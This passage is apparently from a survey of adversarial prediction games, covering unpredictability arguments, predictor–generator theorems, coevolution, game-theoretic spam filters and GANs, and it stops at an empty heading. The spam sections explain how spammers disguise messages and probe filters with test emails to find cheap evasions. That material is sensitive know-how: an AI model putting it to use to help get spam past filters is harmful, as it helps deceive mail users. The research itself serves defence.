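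Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), replied that the argument tacitly assumes the predictor and the person can both finish their calculations. The predictor has to calculate what the person will do, including the person's own calculations, and the person has to calculate what the predictor will conclude. How much computing each needs therefore depends on how much the other does, and there may be no pair of amounts that lets both finish. If only the predictor finishes, its prediction is correct, and if it cannot finish, it has to guess.

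This premise is easy to miss because two different claims sound alike. Lewis and Richardson accept that for any given predictor, there can be a person with enough computing power to avoid its predictions, but Scriven needed one person who could avoid prediction by every possible predictor. Giving that person unlimited time would not help, because the predictor could have unlimited time too, and then both might calculate forever. Lewis and Richardson compared the problem to two countries that each need more weapons than the other to feel safe.

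For deterministic programs, the later theorems support Lewis and Richardson. A diagonal generator has to run its predictor and then reverse the answer, so it needs slightly more time than the predictor. In Hibbard's game, either side can win if its advantage is large enough. Scriven's conclusion holds for someone who can finish the calculation first, but this assumes the person has the resources to do so. Random choice does not establish the stronger claim either because, as Lewis and Richardson note, a person who uses a quantum device to choose is only as unpredictable as the device.

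### Copying a program that may never finish

Brand and Dowe formalized the game and found a case in which the predictor has a lasting advantage. In their version, each player sees only which earlier rounds were matches. A strategy is a set of possible histories, and a player outputs 1 if the current history is in its set and 0 otherwise.

The outcome depends on which sets the rules allow. A set is decidable if some program can determine in finite time whether any given item belongs to it. A set is recursively enumerable if some program eventually outputs "yes" for every item that belongs, but may run forever on items that do not. For example, the set of programs that finish is recursively enumerable. One can confirm that a program belongs by running it until it finishes, but a program that is still running after a year might still finish later.

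With decidable sets, neither side has an advantage and the game has no equilibrium. If the generator chooses its strategy at random with fixed probabilities, some finite list of strategies covers 99% of the probability. A predictor with this list can copy the first strategy until it makes a mistake, then move to the second, and so on. If the generator's strategy is on the list, the predictor eventually reaches it and wins every later round. The generator can use the same method in reverse against any fixed choice by the predictor. Each side can always find a better reply, as in a game won by naming the larger number.

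If the rules allow all recursively enumerable sets, the predictor has a strategy that beats every generator. It numbers all programs from 0 and, after d mistakes, runs program d on the current history. If the generator is using program x, the predictor makes at most x mistakes before it copies the generator forever. When program x never finishes, the predictor's copy doesn't either, so both players output 0 and match. The predictor has no such complete list in the decidable game, because no program can list exactly the programs that always finish. If one could, the diagonal construction would produce another such program that was missing from the list.

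The generator cannot win by reversing this strategy. It would have to output 1 whenever the predictor's program runs forever, but it can never rule out that the program will finish later. Recursively enumerable sets can always be copied but not always reversed. In Hibbard's game, by contrast, every program must finish, so reversing an answer takes only one more step, and any winning method for one side also works for the other.

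Nobody could play this game in practice. A player that has not answered yet may be about to output 1 or run forever, so a referee could not score the round. The number of mistakes could also be enormous, since there are more than 10^300 programs of up to 1,000 bits.

A generator gains nothing from choosing its program at random, because the predictor beats every program it could choose. If the rules let the generator toss a coin in each round, it would win half the time.

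In a related problem, randomness helps the predictor. The generator fixes its sequence in advance, and each bit is 0 if a corresponding program finishes and 1 if it runs for ever. No deterministic predictor can learn all such sequences, because for any such predictor there is one on which every guess is wrong. Brand and Dowe describe a randomised predictor that learns any of them with probability 1, meaning that its share of correct guesses approaches 100%.

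Their predictor gives up some rounds to gather information. For example, it can use three rounds to find out how many of seven programs finish. It first tests whether at least four do, and outputs 1 if so. If the test never ends, the output counts as 0, so it records the answer either way. Two more tests determine the exact number. If five programs finish, the predictor can run all seven until five have finished, conclude that the other two never will, and so learn all seven bits. Ten rounds are enough for 1,023 bits, so the rounds it gives up become a negligible share of the total.

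The predictor needs randomness to start. It receives only matches and mismatches, so it needs some of the generator's bits to work out what its own outputs were. It guesses the first two bits at random, with a one in four chance of getting both right. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 94%, and the predictor can make more attempts.

### Evolving both sides together

In 1998, Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack studied how limited programs might improve by playing each other, which these theorems do not explain. They simulated evolution, in which the best-scoring programs produce slightly altered copies of themselves. One population generated bits, while a "friendly" and a "hostile" population tried to predict them. A generator scored well if the friendly predictors guessed its bits and the hostile ones did not. Ficici and Pollack varied the rewards to see which conditions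 would keep the populations improving.

Either kind of predictor alone is likely to cause problems. With only friendly predictors, a generator can score perfectly by always producing 0, so nothing needs to improve. With only hostile ones, it may become so irregular that every predictor is right about half the time, which leaves evolution no better predictors to select. A generator facing both kinds has to produce a pattern that friendly predictors can learn and hostile ones cannot. Ficici and Pollack made the generators deterministic. Fair coin tosses would have kept both kinds of predictor at about half, with no pattern to learn.

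Even so, competition does not guarantee continued progress. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) cites Ficici and Pollack's work for two ways such contests stall. One side can collapse, or both can settle into a stable state and produce nothing new. Ficici and Pollack called the second outcome a "mediocre stable state" because the players stop improving long before they play well.

Moran and Pollack returned to the problem in 2019 with players limited to a fixed number of internal states. Competition alone and cooperation alone each made the players more complex than random mutation would have, and a mixture of the two made them the most complex. But the more complex players were not always more skilled. Later analysis of the same game showed that much of the evolved structure could be useless to the players.

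## Spam filters and senders who rewrite their messages

In spam filtering, the filter is the predictor and the spammer is the generator. The spammer is more constrained than a program that can output either 0 or 1 without penalty, because a message that gets past the filter is useless if it no longer sells anything. The filter can err by blocking a genuine message or by letting an advertisement through, and the first mistake usually does more harm. Spam therefore suits a game in which both sides face tradeoffs.

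### The spammer's cheapest disguise

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, analysed a game between Classifier and Adversary, which in their spam example are the filter and the spammer. The spammer can alter spam but not other people's legitimate messages. Each change subtracts from the spammer's score, and each spam message that gets through adds a fixed amount. In their experiments, the filter gained 1 point for each message it classified correctly and lost 1 for each spam message it missed. It lost 10, 100 or 1,000 points, depending on the experiment, for each legitimate message it blocked.

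They studied naive Bayes, the standard type of spam filter at the time. It counts how often each word appears in past spam and in past legitimate mail, and treats the words as independent of one another. A message's score is:

ln(P(spam) / P(legitimate)) + Σ ln(P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate))

Here xᵢ indicates whether word i is present. The filter blocks any message whose score is above a threshold, which depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose a correct decision gains 1 point, letting spam through loses 1, and blocking a legitimate message loses 10. The filter should then block a message only when the odds of spam are above (1 + 10)/(1 + 1), or 5.5 to 1, which is a probability of about 85%. If blocking a legitimate message loses 1,000 points, the probability must be above about 99.8%.

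A spammer can lower the score by adding innocent words. Suppose "agenda" appears in 10% of legitimate messages and 2% of spam. Adding it lowers the score by about 1.7. If "seminar" appears in 5% of legitimate messages and 2% of spam, adding it lowers the score by another 0.9. A spam message that starts 2.5 above the threshold will pass with both words added. If each word costs 1 and a delivered message earns 20, the spammer profits by 18.

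When every added word carries the same penalty, the spammer adds the most effective words first. When penalties differ, finding the set of words that gets the message past the filter with the smallest total penalty is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Dalvi and colleagues rounded the scores so that a standard method could find a nearly optimal set quickly.

### A filter that expects the disguise

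The filter can counter this by working out which original messages the spammer would have turned into the received message, x′. The probability that a spam message arrives as x′ is the sum of the probabilities of those originals. The sum includes x′ itself only if the spammer would have sent it unaltered, either because it already passed the filter or because disguising it was not worthwhile. The filter then compares this sum with the probability of x′ in legitimate mail.

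In the example, the disguised message scores about 0.1 below the threshold, and removing either added word would put it back above. Every change in a cheapest disguise is necessary in this way, because otherwise the spammer could save money by leaving it out. The filter therefore has far fewer possible originals to consider.

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to the list. They simulated the spammer. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages each filter missed when the penalty for blocking a legitimate message was 10.

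| Spammer's method | Ordinary filter | Filter that expects disguises |
|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 94 | – |
| Adds words at 1 each | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words at 0.1 per character | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces words with synonyms at 1 each | 408 | 164 |

Adding words to spam completely defeated the ordinary filter, but the filter built to account for added words did about as well as if the spam had not been disguised. Synonyms were harder to handle, even though the spammer could use only single-word replacements from a dictionary database.

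These tests favoured the filter, which was given the spammer's exact method and how difficult each change was, while the spammer assumed it was facing an ordinary filter. In the tests with added words, the new filter blocked no legitimate messages and the ordinary filter blocked two. The new filter was designed on the assumption that a rational spammer would disguise any message that looked like spam and was easy to disguise, so it classified such a message as legitimate if it arrived undisguised. A lazy spammer who sent the original message unaltered would therefore get through.

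The researchers also let the spammer and the filter keep adapting to each other. In each round, the spammer fitted a naive Bayes model to the filter's latest decisions and added the words that now looked most innocent. The filter's results kept alternating between two levels. Once spammers use an innocent word heavily, it becomes a sign of spam, so they drop it. The word then starts to look innocent again, and spammers can reuse it.

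### Learning about a filter by testing it

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) objected that spammers rarely have perfect knowledge of a filter. But a spammer can open an account that the filter protects, send messages to it and see which ones arrive. Lowd and Meek asked how many of these tests the spammer needs to find a disguise that requires few changes to the message. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts.

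Their results cover linear filters, which add up a weight for each feature of a message and compare the total with a threshold. Naive Bayes is one example. If the features can take any numerical value and each unit of change has a fixed price, the spammer can come as close as desired to the cheapest disguise. The method has four steps:

1. Change the blocked message into the accepted one, one feature at a time, until the filter's decision changes.
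2. Adjust the last feature changed until the message is almost exactly at the threshold.
3. Change each of the other features in turn until the decision changes again. The smaller the change needed, the larger that feature's weight.
4. Go back to the original spam and change only the feature that lowers the score most for its price.

The number of tests grows only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the numbers involved, so the method remains practical for large filters.

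Words are harder because they are either present or absent. A word with a small weight may affect the decision only in combination with particular other words, and even finding out whether a word ever matters is NP-complete. But Lowd and Meek proved that if all changes count equally, the spammer can find a disguise that uses at most twice the minimum number of changes, without knowing every weight. The spammer starts with a message the filter accepts and repeatedly undoes a difference from the original spam, or replaces two differences with a single new one, as long as the filter still accepts the result.

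To see why this works, suppose the search has stopped at a disguise with nine changes, but another disguise needs only four. Assume for simplicity that the two share no changes and that the score has to fall by 12. At least one of the four changes must then lower the score by 3 or more. None of the nine changes can be dropped, so any eight of them lower the score by less than 12. If those eight are split into four pairs, at least one pair lowers it by less than 3. The spammer could replace that pair with the stronger single change, so the search would not have stopped.

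Lowd and Meek tested this on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that their recipients had labelled. The simulated spammer could add or remove words from a list of 23,000. The median disguise against naive Bayes needed 23 changes and used about 14% more changes than the minimum. Against a maximum entropy filter, which is also linear, it needed 10 changes and used about 17% more than the minimum. No disguise exceeded the minimum by more than 50%.

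The median number of test messages was high, at 261,000 and 119,000. Using only the 1,000 most common words reduced these to about 25,000 and 10,000. Sending that many tests could still be worthwhile for a spammer who plans to send the same text to millions of people, but a provider might notice the tests or retrain its filter before they finish. Lowd and Meek did not test a filter that changes over time.

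### When the filter moves first

If a spammer can learn this much from testing, a cautious designer should assume the spammer will see the finished filter. Brückner and Scheffer (2011) made this assumption in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*. The players in their game are a "learner", which chooses the filter, and a "data generator", which represents both spammers and legitimate senders.

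Write each message as a list of numbers x, and the filter's weights as a list w. The score w·x is the sum of each number multiplied by its weight, and the filter blocks messages that score above zero. There are n training messages. The label yᵢ of message i is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, and the sender may change message xᵢ to xᵢ′. The two sides' costs are:

Filter: Σ aᵢ L(w·xᵢ′, yᵢ) + (r/2)‖w‖²

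Sender: Σ bᵢ M(w·xᵢ′, yᵢ) + (ρ/n) Σ ½‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖²

L and M are the two sides' losses on each message's score, while aᵢ and bᵢ measure how much each message matters to them. The filter's second term penalises large weights through the sum of their squares, which discourages the filter from relying on chance patterns in the training messages. The sender's second term is the manipulation cost, which grows with the square of the distance that each message moves. A larger ρ penalises changes more heavily.

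Training the filter then means finding the w that minimises the filter's loss, given that the sender will respond to that w with the changes that minimise the sender's loss. If several responses are equally good for the sender, the filter is trained against the one that is worst for it. Two-level problems like this are usually hard to solve, and they are NP-hard even when everything is linear.

Here the sender's best response has a simple form, which makes the problem much easier. The score changes only when the message moves in the direction of w. A sideways move would add to the distance without affecting the score, so the sender avoids it. More formally, at the sender's minimum the slope of the cost is zero:

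bᵢ M′(w·xᵢ′, yᵢ) w + (ρ/n)(xᵢ′ − xᵢ) = 0

M′ is the rate at which the sender's loss rises with the score. Rearranging gives:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ − (n bᵢ/ρ) M′(w·xᵢ′, yᵢ) w

The change is therefore always a multiple of w, so the filter only has to calculate one number for each message instead of considering every possible rewrite. Standard software can then find a solution that no small adjustment improves, although a better one may exist.

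### A worked example

Suppose the sender's loss is the score, so M′ = 1, and every message matters equally, so bᵢ = 1/n. The sender then subtracts w/ρ from each message, which lowers its score by ‖w‖²/ρ. With weights of (2, 1), ‖w‖² is 2² + 1² = 5. If ρ is 5, each score falls by 1.

A message (1, 1) scores 3, and the sender changes it to (0.6, 0.8), which scores 2. Ignoring the common factor of 1/n, this change has a cost of 0.5 and a gain of 1. Reducing only the first number, to 0.5, would lower the score by the same amount but at a cost of 0.625. In the best direction, lowering the score by s has a gain of s and a cost of s²/2, so the gain minus the cost is greatest at s = 1.

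The filter still blocks this message, since its new score of 2 is above zero. A spam message that began at 0.5 would fall to −0.5 and get through. The filter therefore has to be trained to give unaltered spam a higher score. Brückner and Scheffer show that this version of the game is equivalent to a known variant of the support vector machine, a linear classifier trained to leave a gap on both sides of its threshold. The training targets for an ordinary support vector machine are scores of at least 1 for spam and at most −1 for legitimate mail. With a shift of 1, the targets become 2 and 0.

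Raising the weights is not a reliable defence, because the sender can learn from large weights which changes are most rewarding. Doubling the weights to (4, 2) doubles the original score to 6 but quadruples the shift from 1 to 4, so the final score is still 2. Tripling them raises both the original score and the shift to 9, so the final score is zero and the message passes.

Under the linear loss, legitimate senders have as much incentive to lower their scores as spammers do. Brückner and Scheffer also used a logistic loss, ln(1 + e^z), where z is the score. It rises steeply for messages the filter is likely to block and is almost flat for those that already pass. With the same weights and ρ, a message that scores 3 falls by about 0.89, while one that scores −3 falls by about 0.05. On real email with ρ = 64, the model made about 16 word changes to the average spam message and almost none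 to legitimate ones. This is realistic, since most people don't write email with spam filters in mind.

### When neither side sees the other's move

Email providers do not publish full descriptions of their filters, so assuming that the sender knows everything about the filter may be too pessimistic. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) studies a version of the game in which both sides choose at the same time, so the solution is a Nash equilibrium between the filter and the altered messages.

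The two versions predict different effects from a change in the filter's weights. In the worked example, the filter has weights of (2, 1) and the sender has altered a message to (0.6, 0.8). The Nash version holds that message fixed, so the predicted score rises from 2 to 3 when the weights increase by 50%. The Stackelberg version accounts for the sender's response to the new weights and predicts a score of only 2.25.

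At least one equilibrium exists if both sides' costs are smooth and bowl-shaped and their possible moves are limited. Three further conditions are enough to guarantee that there is only one:

- The two sides' losses have the same curvature at every score.
- The penalties on large weights and large changes are strong enough. If every message matters equally, r × ρ must be greater than 1 in the two filters that the researchers built.
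- The cost of changing one message doesn't depend on changes to the others, or each message matters equally to both sides.

With ρ = 5, for example, r must be above 0.2. If the sender can change messages easily, the filter has to keep its weights smaller. In the researchers' experiments, different starting points still led to the same equilibrium when r × ρ was as low as a quarter of the lower limit. Well below that, some runs failed to settle or moved towards different equilibria.

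Having more than one equilibrium is dangerous because the two sides may choose different ones. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, but two drivers approaching each other will crash if they choose different ones. In the spam game, such a mismatch can cause either side an arbitrarily large loss. Playing the equilibrium is also unsafe if the sender can test the filter first, doesn't know the provider's loss function or fails to act in its own interest. Spammers often test filters, and they can hardly know a provider's exact loss function.

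Brückner and colleagues compared a Nash filter with an ordinary logistic regression filter, both when the Nash filter's assumptions hold and when they don't. They trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages, then tested it on unaltered messages and on messages that a simulated sender had altered according to the equilibrium. They repeated this 100 times for each of four email collections. The scores are F-measures, which combine the share of blocked messages that are spam with the share of spam that the filter blocks. A perfect filter scores 1.

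| Collection | Unaltered: ordinary | Unaltered: Nash | Altered: ordinary | Altered: Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

Using the Nash filter lowers performance when there is no attack and raises it when there is one, by amounts that depend on the data. On the mailing lists, the loss is 0.003 and the gain is 0.018, so the Nash filter is the better choice if the chance of an attack is above about 14%. On the provider's mail, the loss is 0.033 and the gain is 0.013, so the chance would have to be above about 72%.

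### Filters with random weights

Choosing a filter's weights at random can also make the filter harder to learn. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) models a game in which each side chooses a probability distribution and draws its move from it. The sender knows the filter's distribution but not the particular weights drawn. A disguise that just passes one set of weights may fail against another, so the sender needs to make more changes for the same chance of success.

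Randomness also makes the simulated sender less extreme, which may help the filter avoid blocking too much legitimate mail. The researchers argue against requiring a unique equilibrium. Guaranteeing one requires stronger penalties, which can leave the filter trained against an unrealistically weak opponent.

They tested their filter on the TREC 2007 collection, which contains about 75,000 emails from a few months of that year. They set each filter to block 1% of legitimate messages and let a simulated attacker add or remove a growing number of words, starting with those with the largest weights. Without an attack, all the filters performed about equally well. Under attack, the random filter and an older one that prepares for the worst possible changes held up better than an ordinary support vector machine, but a Nash filter did not.

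To explain this result, Rota Bulò and colleagues point to the weights, which were more even in the two successful filters. When no word has a very large weight, the attacker has to change more words to lower the score by the same amount. Secrecy is unlikely to be the explanation, because the attacker had perfect knowledge of each filter. Rota Bulò and colleagues leave open how the even weights relate to the use of randomness. A filter with fixed but even weights might offer much of the same protection.

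### How the filters did on later email

Real changes in spam are a harder test for these filters than simulated attackers, which behave as their designers expect. Brückner and Scheffer used the same four collections, which together hold about 480,000 emails. Three cover between three and seven years each, and TREC 2007 covers about three months. For each collection, they drew 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest 4,000 and trained every type of filter on them. They repeated this 20 times. They then split the later emails into 20 consecutive periods and compared the filters in each, which gave 80 comparisons between any two types across the four collections.

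The table shows how often the Stackelberg filter with logistic sender loss did significantly better or worse than each alternative.

| Compared with | Better | Worse | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 69 | 6 | 5 |
| Logistic regression | 57 | 5 | 18 |
| Stackelberg filter, worst-case sender | 48 | 9 | 23 |
| Support vector machine trained on worst-case changes | 30 | 18 | 32 |
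| Stackelberg filter, linear sender loss | 23 | 10 | 47 |
| Nash logistic regression | 16 | 14 | 50 |

The logistic Stackelberg filter clearly beat the two filters that ignored the sender. The 80 comparisons are not independent, because the same 20 trained filters appear in every period of a collection, but 69 wins to 6 is too large a difference to dismiss. The logistic Stackelberg filter also did better than the version that modeled the sender as purely hostile, which supports the view that the spammer's gain is not simply the filter's loss.

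The result against the Nash filter is effectively a tie. The Nash filter did even better against the plain support vector machine, with 72 wins and no losses. So the test supports preparing for a sender who reacts, but does not show whether to assume the sender sees the filter first.

Most of the filters performed similarly on TREC 2007. Brückner and Scheffer suggest that spam changed too little in such a short period for anticipating changes to matter. On the provider's mail, the game-based filters' advantage shrank as the number of training messages increased towards 3,200, and they generally took much longer to train. They are therefore most useful when a provider has few labelled messages and cannot retrain often.

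None of the spammers in these collections had seen the tested filters. They were reacting to other filters, changing their products or copying each other. The results show that training a filter against a plausible sender prepares it for some of the changes that later occurred, but not that real spammers chose the changes the model predicts.

Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) later reached a similar result with a different model of the sender in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*. They dropped the assumption that the sender has a single best response. Their simulated spammer also creates new messages by choosing how likely each word is to appear, so each word is either present or absent, as in a real email. The 2011 model allows a message to contain 0.6 of a word.

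Benfield and colleagues trained filters on the 2,000 oldest messages in a collection that runs to 2007 and tested them on each later year. An ordinary logistic regression filter became steadily worse. The new filter was generally no better than the ordinary one up to 2001, and often worse, but did noticeably better in later years. From 2003 on, at least one of its seven settings beat the 2011 Stackelberg filter each year, though choosing the best setting after seeing the results favours the new filter. Its performance also depended heavily on where the calculation started.

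The settings controlled how much artificial spam went into the training data. Amounts equal to 5% or 7.5% of the real spam worked best, while 25% worked worst in almost every year. Too much artificial spam trains the filter against attacks that real spammers don't make.

### Where the costs come from

All these filters depend on an assumption about the spammer's penalty for changing a message, which affects both which words the spammer will change and how many. With the squared distances in the Stackelberg game, the spammer changes every feature in proportion to its weight. With a fixed penalty per unit of change, as in Lowd and Meek's first result, the spammer changes only the feature that gives the largest fall in score relative to its penalty. If the weights are (2, 1), that is the first feature when the penalties are equal, but the second when the first feature's penalty is three times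 the second's. The choice of words to protect therefore depends on the penalties, and a designer who misjudges them will protect the wrong ones.

The same problem arises in strategic classification, the study of people who change their behaviour or records to get a better decision from a published rule, such as the parents with an attic full of unread books. Vorobeychik notes that this field and security research have borrowed little from each other, despite their similar mathematics. Security researchers usually measure the cost of a change as the distance between the old and new data, while those in strategic classification prefer fixed prices or separable costs, a difference Vorobeychik attributes mainly to mathematical convenience. Neither method accounts for whether a reworded advertisement still sells the product.

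In a field experiment in Kenya, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight measured large differences in the cost of changing different features. If a rule gave the same weight to texts sent, calls made and calls received, the measured costs imply that a person who wanted a higher score would increase texts by roughly 16 times as much as calls made and 37 times as much as calls received. A squared-distance cost with a single ρ would predict equal changes in all three.

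Spammers are unlikely to take part in such an experiment, so their costs have to be estimated from their messages. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate ρ by training Nash filters on old emails and checking which value worked best on slightly newer ones. The value made almost no difference on those emails, although it mattered on much later ones. They concluded that ρ is difficult to estimate without labelled examples of future spam or other knowledge of the spammers.

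Rewriting can also become easier after a filter is in place. A language model that easily rewords an advertisement while keeping its meaning would correspond to a lower ρ. In the worked example, halving ρ from 5 to 2.5 doubles the fall in score from 1 to 2, so a filter designed for ρ = 5 would let more spam through. Such a model could also make more extensive changes than the single-word synonym substitutions that got 408 of 481 messages past the ordinary filter in 2004.

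Rewording a message helps a spammer only against the parts of a filter that examine the message's words. In Lowd and Meek's experiment, the spammer could not begin the search in 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% of runs against the maximum entropy filter. In those runs, the spammer could exchange words only in the bodies of the two starting messages, and no such exchange changed the filter's decision. Lowd and Meek thought that a spammer could often get around this by editing the subject line or starting with a different pair of messages.

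## Generative adversarial networks, in which one network forges and another detects

In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, the generator turns random numbers into data and gains when the predictor mistakes its output for a genuine item. Unlike a spammer, who loses something with every change to an advertisement, the generator faces no penalty for how much it changes the numbers. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the method in 2014 in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, comparing the generator to counterfeiters and the predictor to the police. GANs are used to produce new data, usually images, that resemble a given collection.

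### Two networks and one payoff

Both players are neural networks, which turn input numbers into output numbers through layers of simple calculations with adjustable weights. The generator G takes a list of random numbers z and outputs an item G(z), such as the pixels of an image. The predictor, which the paper calls the discriminator, takes an item x and outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that x is genuine. Both play for the same value:

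V(D, G) = E[ln D(x)] + E[ln(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average, over genuine items in the first term and over forgeries in the second. V is close to its maximum of zero when the predictor gives genuine items a probability near 1 and forgeries a probability near 0. Training raises V by changing the predictor's weights and lowers it by changing the generator's:

1. Draw a batch of genuine items and generate a batch of forgeries.
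2. Adjust the predictor's weights slightly in the direction that raises V fastest.
3. Generate a new batch of forgeries.
4. Adjust the generator's weights slightly in the direction that lowers V fastest.

The generator never receives a genuine image. It learns about the collection only from the predictor's calculations of how a small change to each pixel would affect D. The method cannot directly train a generator of words, because a word cannot change by a small amount.

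Early forgeries are so poor that the predictor confidently rejects them, which leaves the generator with little guidance. When D is 0.01 for a forgery, ln(1 − D) falls at a rate of only 0.01 as the predictor's underlying score (the log-odds that the item is genuine) rises. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained the generator to raise ln D instead, which rises at a rate of 0.99. The equilibrium is the same, but as Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out, the game is no longer zero-sum.

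The first results were promising but hard to judge. On handwritten digits, the new method had an estimated log-likelihood of 225 (higher is better), compared with 214 for the best of three earlier methods. On faces, it had 2,057 compared with 2,110, but the difference was within the margin of error. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that such estimates are unreliable for data as complex as images, and described their samples only as competitive.

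### The best predictor and the ideal forger

Let p be the share of genuine items that are of a particular kind, and g the share of forgeries that are of that kind. These items contribute p ln D + g ln(1 − D) to V. At the maximum, the slope with respect to D is zero:

p/D − g/(1 − D) = 0, so D = p/(p + g)

If a kind of item is three times as common among genuine items as among forgeries, the best predictor gives it a probability of 75%. Putting this formula back into V gives:

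V = −ln 4 + 2 × JSD(p, g)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two distributions are. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise, so the generator does best by matching the data distribution exactly. D is then one half for every item, V is −ln 4 (about −1.386), and the predictor does no better than chance.

For example, suppose that 80% of genuine items are circles and 20% are squares, and that the generator can set its own share of circles directly. The table shows how the best predictor responds. The last column assumes that half of the items the predictor sees are genuine.

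| Circles among forgeries | D for a circle | D for a square | V | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.29 | −1.285 | 65% |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.386 | 50% |
| 100% | 0.44 | 1.00 | −1.237 | 60% |

If too few of the forgeries are circles, a circle is a sign that an item is genuine, and if none are squares, any square must be genuine. When 80% of the forgeries are circles, the same share as among genuine items, shape provides no information. The generator could then change its mix without any immediate loss, just as a player of matching pennies can choose either side against an opponent who flips a fair coin, but the predictor would learn to exploit the change.

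### A forger without a victim

A GAN's designer controls both networks and wants the generator to win. The predictor is a tool for training the generator, and the designer can discard it afterwards. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* suggests that the predictor is more like a teacher than an adversary, since it estimates how the forgeries differ from the data and passes that estimate to the generator. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers needed many thousands of test messages to learn about a filter, whereas a GAN's generator receives this guidance at every update.

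Success also means something different, because a perfect generator of faces has learned how faces vary, and a picture of someone who does not exist is not in itself a false claim. The picture can deceive people if someone presents it as a photograph. Goodfellow said in an interview with Bauman (2025), *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*, that the equilibrium, where the predictor can only guess at random whether each image is real, had seemed theoretical in 2014, but that AI fakes could now be very hard to recognise.

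A predictor may be right only half the time because it is weak, rather than because the forgeries match the data. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged a related problem. Other researchers had found images that a classifier confidently recognises even though they lack the features a person would look for, which suggested that a generator could fool the predictor without making realistic images.

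### Earlier games between networks

Schmidhuber (2019) traces the idea of training two networks against each other to artificial curiosity, a method from 1990. One network produces outputs, such as actions, and the other predicts their effects. The first is rewarded when the second is wrong, so it favours actions whose effects the second has not yet learned to predict. Schmidhuber considers GANs an application of this method in which the effect of an output is 1 if it belongs to a given set and 0 otherwise.

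Schmidhuber's other precursor is predictability minimisation, from 1991. An encoder describes each item with several numbers. Predictors are trained to estimate each number from the others, while the encoder is trained to increase their errors. If an encoder described people by their height in centimetres and again in inches, either number would determine the other, so training would push the encoder to use one of them for different information. Ideally, the numbers end up statistically independent.

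The dispute began during the 2014 paper's review for NIPS, the conference that published it. An anonymous reviewer, whom Goodfellow later identified as Schmidhuber, observed that predictability minimisation (PM) turns structured data into independent numbers, while the new method turns independent random numbers into structured data. The reviewer asked whether the new method should be called "inverse PM".

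Goodfellow and colleagues kept their own name and listed three differences in the published paper:

- Competition alone trains a GAN, but in predictability minimisation it only supplements another task.
- A GAN's generator gives the predictor a whole item to judge, whereas predictability minimisation compares single numbers.
- A GAN is a minimax game, whereas predictability minimisation is an ordinary optimisation problem.

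Schmidhuber counters that predictability minimisation is also a minimax game, because its encoder maximises the same quantity that its predictors minimise. The two methods still differ, since predictability minimisation removes structure from data, while a GAN creates structure from noise. Goodfellow wrote in 2017 that he saw no significant connection between them.

The argument from artificial curiosity is stronger, because there, as in a GAN, one network gains from the other's prediction errors. But a new image almost never exactly matches one in the collection, so a predictor that saw only the generator's outputs would learn to answer 0 every time. A GAN's predictor also needs genuine images, and comparing the two sources makes its answers useful to the generator. There is therefore a good case that artificial curiosity is an ancestor of GANs, but calling them an application of it understates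 what the 2014 paper added. Schmidhuber still argues for the connection. The blogger akmaier, in *Five Months in Munich*, describes an essay with figures from January 2026 that links a paper of August 1991 to the GAN.

### Why training can go round in circles

The proof that forgeries will come to match the data assumes that the predictor reaches its best response before each generator update and that the generator can adjust each item's probability separately, as in the example with circles and squares. In a real network, each weight affects the probabilities of many items. Another reviewer objected that the result "says nothing about realistic situations". Goodfellow and colleagues replied that it shows that the training criterion is sensible, and they acknowledge in the published paper that the proofs do not apply to networks in practice.

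Even a game with one number per player may never settle. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* uses the payoff xy, where one player chooses x to lower it and the other chooses y to raise it. We can think of x as the position of a forgery, with genuine items at 0, and of y as how steeply the predictor's suspicion rises with position. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both players take a step of size s at the same time, the new values are:

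x′ = x − sy and y′ = y + sx

Squaring and adding them gives:

x′² + y′² = (1 + s²)(x² + y²)

The players therefore move further from the equilibrium with every step, however small s is. They circle at a constant distance only in the limit of infinitely small steps. Taking turns, as in the 2014 procedure, stops the outward spiral but not the circling. If each update of y uses the new value of x, then x² + y² − sxy stays constant, so for any s below 2 the players stay on an ellipse around the equilibrium.

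One remedy is a gradient penalty, which grows as the predictor's output becomes more sensitive to changes in an item. In this game, the penalty could be (c/2)y², which changes the second update to y′ = y + s(x − cy). The table uses s = 0.5 and c = 1.

| Step | (x, y) without penalty | Distance | (x, y) with penalty | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1.00 | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| 2 | (0.75, 1.00) | 1.25 | (0.75, 0.75) | 1.06 |
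| 4 | (−0.44, 1.50) | 1.56 | (0, 0.56) | 0.56 |
| 6 | (−1.83, 0.69) | 1.95 | (−0.42, 0) | 0.42 |

*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the same reasoning applies to full-sized networks. When the forgeries already match the data, any remaining slope in the predictor's scores pushes the generator away again. The penalty flattens the scores, so the generator can stay where it is.

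### Collapse onto a few outputs

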